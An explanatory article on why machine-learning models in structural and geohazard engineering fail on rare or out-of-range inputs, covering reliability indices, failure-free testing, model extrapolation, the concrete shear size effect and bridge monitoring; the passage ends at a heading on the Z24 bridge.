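# How machine-learning models fail on rare inputs in structural and geohazard engineering, and how redundancy and manual checks contain the failures

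## What the models do and how engineers measure reliability

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples so that the model can produce answers for new cases. Structural engineers and earth scientists now use such models in work on which lives depend. The models help engineers judge whether a beam or a bridge is strong enough, and help warn people of geohazards, which are dangers arising from the ground, such as earthquakes, landslides, rockfalls and dam-foundation failures. The relation between a beam's dimensions and its strength is written down by people in a building code, whereas a learned model's training procedure extracts it from data.

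| Use | An input | An output |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the strength of a structural member | Width, depth, concrete strength and steel content of a beam | The shear force at which the beam breaks |
| Replacing a slow physical simulation with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of it | A record of ground shaking and the stiffness of each floor of a building | The largest sideways movement of each storey |
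| Structural health monitoring, the use of sensors on a structure to detect damage from changes in its behaviour | A week of vibration readings from a bridge deck | A score for how far the vibration departs from its normal pattern |
| Reading inspection images | A drone photograph of a concrete pier | The outline of each crack |
| Earthquake warning | The first seconds of shaking at several stations | An estimate of the shaking about to reach a city |
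| Landslide warning | Three days of rainfall and the wetness of the soil | The probability of a slide in the next 24 hours |

Many warning systems in this field use thresholds that engineers set by hand. Failures of these systems are not evidence about the error rate of learned models.

### Training data, test data and unfamiliar inputs

Developers divide their examples into training data and test data. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the training data, then run it on the test data to measure how well it does on new cases. Both sets usually come from the same source, such as one group of laboratories, one bridge, or one thirty-year record of storms. A good test score is evidence that the model works on more cases from that source. It does not measure how well the model handles out-of-distribution inputs, which come from conditions that the training data do not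 represent.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, states that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. The training examples are the model's only specification, and no developer can collect an example of every possible input. The report explains that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right answer for an input between two known examples lies between the two known answers. This assumption gives no guidance for inputs beyond the outermost examples. A model's performance can drop abruptly. In a drone race that the report describes, a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the organisers altered the track slightly.

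An edge case is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary inputs, that the developers neither designed the system for nor tested it on. For example, a model that predicts the shear strength of concrete beams might have been trained only on beams between 200 and 600 millimetres deep. Edge cases can reach such a model in three ways.

- A value lies beyond the training range. A designer enters a beam 1,500 millimetres deep. A simple range check catches this, provided somebody has written one.
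- Each value is ordinary but the combination is new. The data may include deep beams, beams of high-strength concrete and beams with very little steel, but no beam with all three properties. Every range check passes it.
- The inputs are familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed. Corrosion has eaten the steel inside an old beam whose drawings still show the original bars. Or a wildfire has stripped a slope, and a storm that the ground used to absorb now sends mud into the valley. Checks on the inputs cannot find this, because the change is in something that the model does not measure.

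New combinations of inputs are far more common than one might expect. If ten inputs are each divided into low, middle and high, there are 59,049 combinations, and 300 laboratory specimens can cover at most 300 of them, or about half a percent. Many of the combinations never occur in real buildings, but the designer has no list of those that do.

Models can also fail on rare cases that are in the training data. Training normally minimises the average error, so a model can gain accuracy on common cases by giving up accuracy on rare ones. If one storm in a hundred causes a slide, a model that never predicts a slide is right 99 times in a hundred. The National Academies list this trade-off among three causes of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data met in use, because the errors multiply when rare cases become more frequent. The other two causes they list are gaps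 in the training data and training on simulations, which developers often use because real records of rare and dangerous events are hard to collect.

### Silent failures, missed events and false alarms

A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error message, low-confidence flag or other sign of trouble. A missed event is a real danger for which a warning system gives no warning, or too weak a one. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not exist.

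Suppose a model tracks the frequencies at which a road bridge vibrates. Damage lowers these frequencies by making the bridge less stiff, while frost raises them by stiffening the asphalt. If a girder cracks during a cold spell, the two effects may cancel, so the model's score stays normal and the operator gets no warning of the damage (a missed event). In a heatwave hotter than any weather in the training year, soft asphalt lowers the frequencies of an undamaged bridge, and the operator gets a false alarm.

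Suppose a landslide model was trained mostly on short summer storms. A week of steady rain on melting snow saturates the ground without a single intense hour. The model's output stays at "low probability" and the slope moves, which is another missed event. A cloudburst on dry, well-drained soil may instead cause a false alarm, and a village evacuates unnecessarily. Now suppose the rain gauge breaks and a fault message appears on the duty officer's screen. If a slide follows without a warning, it is still a missed event, but the failure was not silent, because the message gave the officer a reason to check the slope by other means.

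### Safety-critical engineering

A system is safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. To reach that level, they identify the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of each, assign every component a share of the permitted risk, and add safeguards until the total is low enough. In many industries they then present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient in the system's intended environments. The method has a strong record in commercial aviation, where the fatality risk in jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once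 a day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

Learned models fit badly into this procedure. Their outputs are always approximate, and inspectors cannot search their opaque internal workings for gaps. The committee compared a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on ImageNet (a standard test of image recognition), with the failure rates below one in a billion that functional-safety standards allow in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because an error on one photograph is not equivalent to the failure of a whole subsystem, but the gap is too large for any choice of unit to close. The committee judged it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other. It still expects learned models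 to help infrastructure operators detect failures and anticipate floods.

Engineers therefore need safeguards outside the model as well as inside it. A fallback is the safe action or simpler method that engineers use when they do not trust a model's output. An ensemble is several models, or several runs of one model, whose outputs engineers combine or compare. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a task. It is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for the same reason. An independent check is verification by a person or method that does not rely on the work being checked. A mandatory review is a check that a law, standard or contract requires before a design or decision takes effect. Independent checks and mandatory reviews are both weakened by automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

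### The reliability index

In *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues distinguish two senses of reliability. The broad sense covers everything a structure must do during its design life. The narrow sense concerns the treatment of uncertainty and is usually measured by the reliability index, β, which structural engineers use to express a tolerable risk.

Call the strength of a member R and the effect of the loads on it E. The margin between them is g = R − E, and the member fails when g is zero or less. Neither quantity is known exactly, so the margin has an average and a standard deviation, and β is the first divided by the second: the distance from failure in standard deviations. If a beam can carry 500 units on average with a standard deviation of 40, and the load effect averages 310 with a standard deviation of 30, the margin averages 190 with a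 standard deviation of 50 (the square root of 40² + 30²), and β is 3.8. For a margin that follows the normal bell curve, the failure probability is

Pf = Φ(−β),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(−3.8) is 0.000072, or about 7 in 100,000.

BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends a minimum reliability index of 3.8 for reliability class RC2 over a reference period of 50 years. RC2 corresponds to consequence class CC2, which covers structures, such as homes and office buildings, whose failure would have medium consequences for human life. Grandstands and concert halls belong to a higher class with a minimum of 4.3, and greenhouses and farm storage buildings belong to a lower class with a minimum of 3.3.

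A value of β means little without its reference period. For the same homes and offices, EN 1990:2002 gives β = 4.7 over one year, a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. This is about as strict as 3.8 over 50 years, because the failure probability over fifty independent years is roughly fifty times the yearly one. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), gives a one-year β of 4.2 for the most common design situation. Over fifty independent years, that falls to about 3.2, which is less strict than 3.8.

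The current revision of the European standards keeps the target. *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, still calls 3.8 the "central" reference value for a 50-year design life, although national authorities choose the value. The consequence classes now run from CC0 to CC4.

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) calculated the reliability index β for 810 design cases in steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. The average was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted rules for combining loads the designer follows. Under the rule with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. They caution that these values depend on their assumptions, and note that nobody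 has reported higher failure rates in about twenty years of use.

EN 1990:2002 describes the failure probabilities associated with β as notional values for calibrating codes and comparing structures. They do not predict how many buildings will collapse, and they leave out human error, on which the actual frequency of failure depends heavily. Formichi confirms that the new version makes no allowance for gross human error either. When a learned model's strength prediction is wildly wrong for an unfamiliar beam, the mistake is more like a gross error than the ordinary scatter of material strengths, and β does not account for the risk a designer takes by accepting it.

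### What failure-free tests can prove

Developers of strength models usually publish an average error, which can hide a serious error on a single beam. If a model is off by 5 percent on 299 beams and overestimates the strength of one more by 60 percent, the average error is 5.2 percent.

A more demanding approach is to define a dangerous error, such as an overestimate large enough to use up the safety margin, and count how often it occurs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the usual statistical model, in which every test has the same probability p of failing and the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is the value at which this chance equals 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural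 logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 41,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 3.8 |
| 2.3 million | 1.3 in a million | 4.7 |

Supporting the figure for an ordinary home or office takes about 41,000 tests with no dangerous errors, or about 66,000 with one. Structural test databases, including collections of reinforced-concrete wall tests, commonly hold a few hundred specimens, and developers use most of them for training. A perfect score on 300 held-out specimens would be compatible with one dangerous error in every hundred predictions.

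Nobody tested the formulas in the building codes 41,000 times either, and a dangerous overestimate of strength brings a building down only if a heavy load also arrives. Proving reliability by counting alone takes 41,000 tests, but the code-makers needed fewer because they assumed more about the errors. Köhler and colleagues treat the ratio of real to predicted strength as a random quantity whose distribution has a known shape. For steel in bending, real strength averages 15 percent above the prediction with a scatter of 5 percent, and for pile foundations the scatter is 20 percent. Engineers can use such a curve to calculate the probability of an extreme error that no laboratory has observed. They could do the same for a learned model, but only where its errors follow the same curve, and there is no reason to expect that on unfamiliar inputs.

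Counting test failures also assumes that the tests are independent, but specimens from one laboratory often share a concrete batch, a loading rig and a research question. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that independence, using self-driving cars as one example. Under its cautious assumptions, further failure-free tests eventually lower confidence in the safety claim, because a long run without failures would also occur if each test merely repeated the last. The count also treats every input as equally likely to cause a failure. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) rejects this assumption for learned models, given what researchers know about how they fail, and concludes that a measured failure rate can be a poor estimate of the true one.

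Even 41,000 independent tests provide no evidence about conditions absent from the test set. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) splits a model's total failure probability into two parts. The first is the failure rate within the model's intended scope multiplied by the share of inputs within that scope, and the second is the same product for inputs outside it. Representative tests estimate only the failure rate within the scope. In the paper's example, a model that recognises German stop signs, the second part is zero only if the operator can guarantee that nobody ever uses the model out of scope. If one input in a thousand fell outside the scope and the model failed on half of those, they would add 50 failures per 100,000 inputs, seven times the whole target.

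Structural engineers already apply this principle to physical experiments. Under EN 1990:2002, a test result is valid only for the specifications and loads tested, and extending it requires additional information from earlier tests or from theory. Mechanics can supply that theory for a design formula, but a model fitted to a few hundred specimens has no such theory behind it unless its developers build the mechanics in.

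## Why strength predictions go wrong outside the test data

A machine-learning model with no mechanics built into it still returns a strength for a beam of any size. Far from the training data, that prediction depends more on the type of model than on the beam. Engineers commonly predict strength with tree ensembles, neural networks and Gaussian processes, which err in different directions.

### What common models do beyond their data

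A decision tree sorts examples with yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether a beam is deeper than 350 millimetres, until each group, or leaf, holds only a few similar examples. For a new beam, the tree returns the average strength of the training beams in the same leaf. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the predictions of many trees. If two beams differ only in depth, and both are deeper than the largest depth in any of the questions, they reach the same leaves and get the same predicted strength. *Progression* (2024), a statistics paper, compared four methods on simulated data well outside the training range, and the ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario. A variant that fits a sloping line in each neighbourhood did much better.

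A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so the output of a network of ReLUs consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. Training places the kinks where the data curve, and beyond the last kink the output continues in a straight line indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved this for an idealised two-layer network and found in experiments that the outputs of real networks become almost perfectly straight just outside the data. The proof covers only ReLUs, but *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested a smoother unit that flattens out on one side, and the network's output still diverged on both sides.

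A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, μ, which is the answer it gives before it has any data, and adds a correction from each training example:

estimate at x = μ + w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

The weights w come from the training data. The kernel k measures how strongly a training example influences the estimate at x, and a stationary kernel depends only on the separation between them. As x moves away from the training data, every k shrinks towards zero and the estimate returns to the prior mean μ. According to *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023), all regular stationary kernels behave this way. The length-scale setting determines how quickly the estimate returns to μ, and a wide gap between data points can be enough to pull it in that direction. In *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024), removing two time points from a steadily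 rising curve made the estimate sag towards the prior mean.

An invented example shows all three. Suppose the true shear strength of a concrete slab, in kilonewtons per metre of width, is 1500d/(1000 + d), where d is its depth in millimetres. The training data contain two slabs, one 200 millimetres deep with a strength of 250 and one 500 millimetres deep with a strength of 500.

- The tree splits the data halfway, at 350 millimetres, and gives every deeper slab a strength of 500.
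- The network has learned the straight line through the two points, which rises by 0.833 per millimetre.
- The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 375, the average of the two strengths, and the kernel exp(−s²/(2 × 300²)), where s is the separation in millimetres. Fitting the two points gives weights of −318 and +318. For a slab 1,000 millimetres deep, the kernel values are 0.029 and 0.249, so the estimate is 375 + 318 × (0.249 − 0.029), or 445.

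| Depth (mm) | True strength | Tree | ReLU network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (in the data) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 500 | 917 | 445 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,750 | 375 |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 3,417 | 375 |

At 4,000 millimetres the network predicts nearly three times the true strength, an error that could kill people. The other two models predict too little, which only wastes concrete. If the developer had instead trained the models on average shear stress (strength divided by depth), the two training slabs would have stresses of 1.25 and 1.00 megapascals (MPa), and the true value at 4,000 millimetres would be 0.30. The tree would then predict 1.00 and the Gaussian process about 1.13, both more than three times the true value, while the network would predict −1.9, which any designer would recognise as nonsense. A developer might choose between force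 and stress purely for convenience, and the score on ordinary test beams would not show that this choice determines which models are dangerous.

The Gaussian process has one advantage in that its stated uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the data. *TabPFN* (2025) found that a newer model, a neural network pretrained for small tables of data, stays near the last observed value when it predicts beyond the data, much as a tree does.

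### Why a classifier can grow more confident

Some models output a category, such as whether a wall will fail in shear or in bending. A network usually computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two categories gives

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 percent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. In a ReLU network both scores follow straight lines beyond the data, so unless the lines happen to be parallel, the gap keeps growing. A wall ten times larger than any in the database can therefore get a more confident classification than a wall from the middle of it. The calculation measures how far the input lies from the boundary between the categories, and contains no term for how far it lies from the training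 data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100 percent as inputs move farther from the training data in almost any direction. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap between the highest score and the others still grows without limit. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Dimensions and loads can in principle, but pixel brightness cannot, so the theorem does not apply directly to models that classify crack photographs.

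Other designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues proved that if a network's units respond only near training examples, its predictions approach equal probabilities for all categories as inputs move away from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds to an ordinary network an extra category whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

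### How random cross-validation hid a weakness in steel models

A model can also fail on inputs well inside the range of its data. *Beyond development* (Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 3,512 computer simulations of cold-formed steel channels, thin C-shaped members with slots cut into their webs. Each simulation gives the shear force at which one channel fails. The channels differ in their dimensions, slot layout, steel strength and supports.

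The researchers first used ordinary cross-validation. They split the examples at random into ten groups, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They compared 18 types of model by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The paper gives no unit for it. The tree-based models had errors of about 5,000 and the linear models about 21,000, so a developer relying on this test alone would choose a tree-based model.

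Two inputs, steel thickness and slot length, mattered far more than the others, and the data contained only nine combinations of them, with an average of about 390 simulations each. When the simulations are split at random, the training data contains roughly 350 with the same thickness and slot length as any given test simulation, and the model can score well by memorizing these near-copies. The researchers therefore repeated the cross-validation with the simulations grouped by combination, so that each model was tested only on combinations absent from its training data.

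| Model | Root-mean-square error, random groups | Root-mean-square error, whole combinations held out | Median error, random groups | Median error, whole combinations held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned random forest | 5,591 | 37,320 | 684 | 14,241 |
| Untuned random forest | 11,927 | 27,240 | 3,763 | 10,055 |
| Linear model, all inputs | 20,830 | 26,674 | 11,180 | 15,231 |
| Simpler linear model | 20,356 | 24,106 | 3,833 | 4,713 |

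On new combinations, the tuned forest went from best to worst, with an error 6.7 times as large. The simpler linear model, which predicts the logarithm of strength from only thickness, slot length and their product, did 18 percent worse. Tuning made the forest worse on new combinations because the tuned version could consider all 14 inputs at every split, against three for the untuned one. It could therefore separate the nine combinations more sharply, which helps only when the test contains the same nine. The forests failed even on combinations in the middle of the range, because a tree cannot interpolate. It assigns the new channel to a neighbouring combination and returns that combination's strengths, whereas an equation's predictions vary smoothly between combinations.

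A manufacturer that sells only those nine combinations can rely on the score from random groups, but a designer who wants a new thickness needs the grouped score, even though holding out one combination in nine is a harsh test. The linear models have large errors under both tests, so they are hardly good enough for design. However, their score from random groups gave a fair idea of how they would do on a new combination.

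The same caution applies to databases of physical tests, where each series of specimens comes from one laboratory. In *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models*, David, Olalusi and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model on 784 shear tests of concrete beams. The best, a boosted tree ensemble, reached an R² of 0.974, meaning that it accounted for 97.4 percent of the variation in strength. The ratio of real to predicted strength had a scatter of 14 percent, compared with 16 percent for the best mechanics-based model. Some of this small lead may come from near-copies if beams from one series appear in both the training and test data.

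### Omitted variables and models that disagree

Esteghamati and colleagues also used models to predict the drift capacity of reinforced-concrete walls, with data from 164 laboratory tests. Drift capacity is how far the top of a wall can move sideways in an earthquake before the wall loses its strength, as a percentage of the wall's height. In an equation from earlier research, it depends mainly on the wall's slenderness and the shear stress the wall has to carry. The researchers trained the models on 70 percent of the walls and tested them on the remaining 49 or so.

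A random forest that used only those two inputs had an R² of 0.78 on the training walls and 0.68 on the test walls. When the researchers removed the shear stress and gave the forest every other input in the database, its test R² fell by 23.5 percent, to about 0.52, and its error rose by 11 percent. Keeping only the inputs that the forest ranked as most important did not reduce the error. Removing slenderness reduced the test R² of a support vector machine, a different type of model, by 57 percent. Additional inputs could not make up for a missing cause, and a ranking of a model's inputs cannot include a cause that the database lacks.

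In a second experiment, the researchers kept slenderness and added three other inputs. One forest received measurements such as the spacing of the hoops that wrap the vertical bars. Another received different ones, including the vertical load and the amount of hoop steel. Both scored 0.85 on the training walls, but only 0.51 and 0.52 on the test walls. This problem is called underspecification, which means that the data do not determine which of several models is right. The models may agree closely on familiar walls but diverge on an unusual one because they respond to different properties. When hoop steel increased relative to the code requirement, the support vector machine predicted a higher drift capacity and the random forest predicted a lower one. A designer who relied on the forest could conclude that using less hoop steel makes a wall more ductile.

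Only a test with a deliberately different mix of walls can reveal this, because the rival models fit an ordinary test set equally well. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since a different random choice of 49 walls would change them. It is more worrying that the models disagree on the direction, because at least one of them must be wrong about the steel.

### The size effect in concrete shear

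In a well-documented case, a formula for the shear strength of concrete was fitted to small specimens and failed on large ones. A committee fitted it by ordinary regression, without machine learning, but the case illustrates a large extrapolation error in this field. Shear failure can be sudden and catastrophic, as in the sinking of the Sleipner A offshore platform in 1991.

The American Concrete Institute (ACI) adopted the formula in 1963 and kept it essentially unchanged in its 2014 code. The beams used to derive it had an average effective depth (the distance from the top of the beam to the main steel) of 340 millimetres, whereas the foundation slab of the Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles, is 5.4 metres thick. *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that even today only 4 percent of shear tests are on members deeper than one metre.

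Deep members without vertical steel bars, called stirrups, fail at a lower average shear stress than shallow ones. When a slab bends, cracks open from the bottom. Shear can still pass across a crack as long as the stones on its two rough faces interlock. In a deep slab the cracks are further apart at mid-depth, so each one has to open wider for the same stretch of the steel, and the wider crack transmits less. Collins and colleagues give the greatest shear stress that a crack can transmit, in MPa, as

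0.18√f / (0.31 + 24w/(a + 16)),

where f is the strength of the concrete in MPa, w the width of the crack and a the size of the largest stones, both in millimetres. The numerator does not change with depth, but w does.

To test this, the University of Toronto built a strip of slab 4 metres deep, 19 metres long and 250 millimetres wide, and a companion beam 300 millimetres deep from the same concrete. The companion beam failed at an average shear stress of 1.03 MPa and the deep strip at 0.365 MPa, a little over a third as much. By the formula above, the crack in the deep strip can carry the load until it is 3.3 millimetres wide, and the measured widths at failure were reaching that value.

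| Prediction for the 4-metre strip | Load at failure (kN) | Share of the measured load |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 685 | 100% |
| ACI code, 2014 | 2,615 | 382% |
| Canadian code and US bridge code | 675 | 99% |
| ACI code, 2019 | 394 | 58% |

Before the test, the researchers invited engineers and academics to predict the result. Half of the 66 entries were 1.5 to 5.5 times too high, so human experts who could use any formula also extrapolated badly. The Canadian and bridge codes did well because they rest on a theory of cracked concrete that includes crack width. According to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, that theory dates from 1986 and implied a substantial size effect in thick slabs long before anyone had tested one this deep.

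Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, dismiss such contests as a lottery. They analysed a similar one at Berkeley, whose organisers gave entrants the concrete's specified compressive strength but not its tensile strength or fracture energy (the energy needed to extend a crack). Using three realistic sets of values for the missing properties, all consistent with the measured compressive strength, they simulated the same beam and got failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kN. They conclude that the winner, who came within 2.7 percent, was lucky. This is a fair objection to ranking the entrants. It is also a warning for learned models, because a database that records only compressive strength omits the same properties. It does not undermine the size effect, which they accept. They found a scatter of about 22 percent in a group of comparable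 tests, far too little to explain a code prediction 3.8 times too high.

They also describe a hidden safety margin in the code, whose formula sits near the lower edge of the test results, about 65 percent below the average. Developers normally train a learned model to match the middle of the data, so its predictions have no such margin to offset errors on a deep slab. In the invented example above, a tree ensemble trained only on stresses from beams like the 300-millimetre companion would predict about 1.03 MPa for the deep strip, nearly three times too high.

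*Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* (Girotto, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in stress in simulated beams between 1 and 4 metres deep. The 2014 ACI code and the 2005 Eurocode tended to overestimate the strength of deep members. Code writers have since responded, and the 2023 Eurocode agreed much better with the results. Designers can also avoid the problem by adding stirrups, which hold the cracks together. The half of the Toronto strip with a minimum of stirrups carried 3.15 times the load of the other half, partly because its span was shorter.

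### Recent tests on new shapes and materials

Most papers on learned strength models still report only an ordinary test score, but some from 2026 also test the models on inputs from outside the training range. The results on those inputs range from a moderate loss of accuracy to complete failure.

*Learning structural response operators across varying geometries and loads* (2026) tested a surrogate model that predicts how parts with irregular holes deform under load. The paper measured the model's error in three scenarios, first on familiar inputs and then on shapes and loads beyond the training range.

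| Scenario | Familiar inputs | Larger loads or shapes outside the range: load | Larger loads or shapes outside the range: shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17% | 5.02% | 5.85% |
| 2 | 5.85% | 12.88% | 16.20% |
| 3 | 4.18% | 7.55% | 9.14% |

The errors roughly doubled or tripled, and in the second scenario the error in one direction of movement reached 27 percent. The overall pattern of deformation remained correct, but the errors were largest near the hole and the loaded edges, where the response changes steeply. A prediction that looks right for the whole part therefore gives little assurance that it is accurate at the critical points.

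In *Prediction, interpolation and extrapolation of the bonding strength*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled how firmly fibre-reinforced plastic bars grip very strong concrete. They derived a simplified formula from how their learned models extrapolate, checked it against pull-out tests of basalt-fibre bars, and report that it extrapolated well. New physical tests are stronger evidence than another split of old data, though one type of bar is a narrow sample. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) trained a model on concretes whose cement was plain or a blend of two ingredients, and tested it on blends of three and four. A larger database and inputs describing the ingredients' chemistry and physics both improved the predictions. Extrapolating to these blends is milder than extrapolating to a much deeper beam, because the blends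 presumably combine mostly familiar ingredients.

*Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports the clearest failure. Very small dents make steel seem harder than it is, and the paper's models correct for this. They were also tested on fused silica, a glass that shows almost no such effect. The uncorrected measurement was already within 2.2 percent of the true hardness. After correction, the average error was 15.9 percent with a simple linear method, 31 percent with a physically constrained network, and 47 to 67 percent with the other models. None of them flagged the material as unfamiliar.

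### Whether built-in mechanics helps

Knowledge of mechanics can correct a model's extrapolation. In the invented slab example, suppose the developer knows that the reciprocal of the stress rises linearly with depth, and trains the network to predict that reciprocal. The two training values become 0.8 and 1.0, and a ReLU network that continues the line through them reaches 3.33 at 4,000 millimetres, which corresponds to the correct stress of 0.30 MPa. The same network now extrapolates correctly because the quantity it predicts follows a straight line.

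*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* supports this approach and adds a condition. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate a straight-line relation well if the training data vary in every direction, but poorly if one input is constant. Data from a laboratory that always uses the same concrete have this gap. Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises beyond its data only if its internal form matches the process that produced the data, and that in every known remedy a person has supplied the form. This is a strong claim, but the slab example is consistent with it. If the law the developer assumed is wrong for deep slabs, the network's predictions for them will also be wrong, even though they vary just as smoothly.

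A developer who enforces a physical rule only on the training examples may gain nothing outside them, where the rule is most useful. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) used 1,030 concrete samples and assumed that strength grows with the logarithm of age. Enforcing this relation only at ages in the training data did not improve predictions for other ages, and made them worse when there were few training samples. Enforcing it across a range that extended beyond the data brought accuracy at those other ages close to accuracy at the ages in the training data.

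The label "physics-informed" alone is weak evidence that a model extrapolates well. In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and Stavrianidi (2025) state that networks trained to obey physical equations often extrapolate poorly. They continued the training at a few selected points in an extended region, which reduced the error there by 40 percent on average. Other papers report gains that are not evidence of better extrapolation. *Shear strength prediction of RC beams using mechanics-informed machine learning* (2026) gives an R² of 0.95 for its derived equation, but calculates it on the entire dataset, which includes the beams used to derive the equation.

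*A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) describes a network for thin conical shells, which buckle far below the theoretical load if they have small dents. The researchers gave the network an estimate from shell theory as an input and penalised it during training for any prediction above the theoretical maximum. Its test error fell by 44 percent. The resulting design factors are higher than those in existing codes, so a designer who uses them gets a lighter shell with a smaller safety margin. That trade is reasonable for shells like those in the database. It is harder to justify for other shells, because the penalty only discourages predictions above the theoretical maximum, and a dented shell can fail well below it.

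The most relevant evidence for safety comes from fire engineering. Poudel and Sadiksha (2026), in a preprint, trained surrogate models on simulations of beams in fire, then tested them blind on 50 real furnace tests, graded by how far each lay outside the training range. Some of the models had physical constraints and a training penalty that weighted unsafe errors more heavily than safe ones. With an additional guard on the output, the constrained model's worst unsafe error was 31.7 minutes, compared with 210.2 minutes for the unconstrained model. An overestimate of three and a half hours could mean that a beam rated to survive a fire collapses with firefighters still inside. Retraining from a different random start also changed the constrained models' behaviour on unfamiliar beams only a seventh as much. However, the furnace tests could not establish whether any of the surrogates was accurate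 on real beams, because the simulations covered too narrow a range of material properties. The researchers identify wider training data as the most important improvement.

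## Bridge monitoring and inspection in unfamiliar conditions

An engineer runs a strength model once for each design, whereas a monitoring system produces a new result for the same bridge every hour. The monitoring system therefore receives unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose whenever the weather, traffic or sensor behavior changes in a new way.

### From vibration record to damage score

Traffic and wind keep every bridge vibrating slightly. The vibration is strongest at a few natural frequencies, each with its own pattern of movement, called a mode. In a simple structure the natural frequency is proportional to √(k/m), where k is the stiffness and m the mass. A 10 percent loss of stiffness therefore lowers the frequency by about 5 percent.

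A typical system turns vibration into a damage score in four steps.

1. Accelerometers record the movement of the deck, for example for about eleven minutes in every hour.
2. Software calculates how strong the vibration is at each frequency and takes the peaks as the natural frequencies.
3. A model fitted to earlier data predicts what the frequencies should be in the present conditions.
4. The score is the gap between measurement and prediction, and the system raises an alarm when the score leaves set limits.

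In *Damage detection under temperature conditions using PCA*, Soo Lon Wah, Chen and colleagues set the limits three standard deviations above and below the average for the undamaged bridge. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 99.7 percent fall within these limits. With hourly readings, the other 0.3 percent would produce about 26 false alarms a year on a sound bridge, even in familiar weather.

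Most systems are trained only on data from undamaged bridges, because owners do not deliberately damage bridges to collect examples. Zhang and Liang (2025), in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, note that failures rarely happen in a measurable or repeatable way, so healthy readings dominate most datasets. A model of normal behaviour needs no examples of damage, but its alarms usually give little information about what is damaged or where. It also responds to any unfamiliar reading, whether or not the bridge is damaged. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring*, add that the few available fault records are often spread unevenly across fault types, so a model trained on them may recognise one type well and another hardly at all.

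### The Z24 bridge

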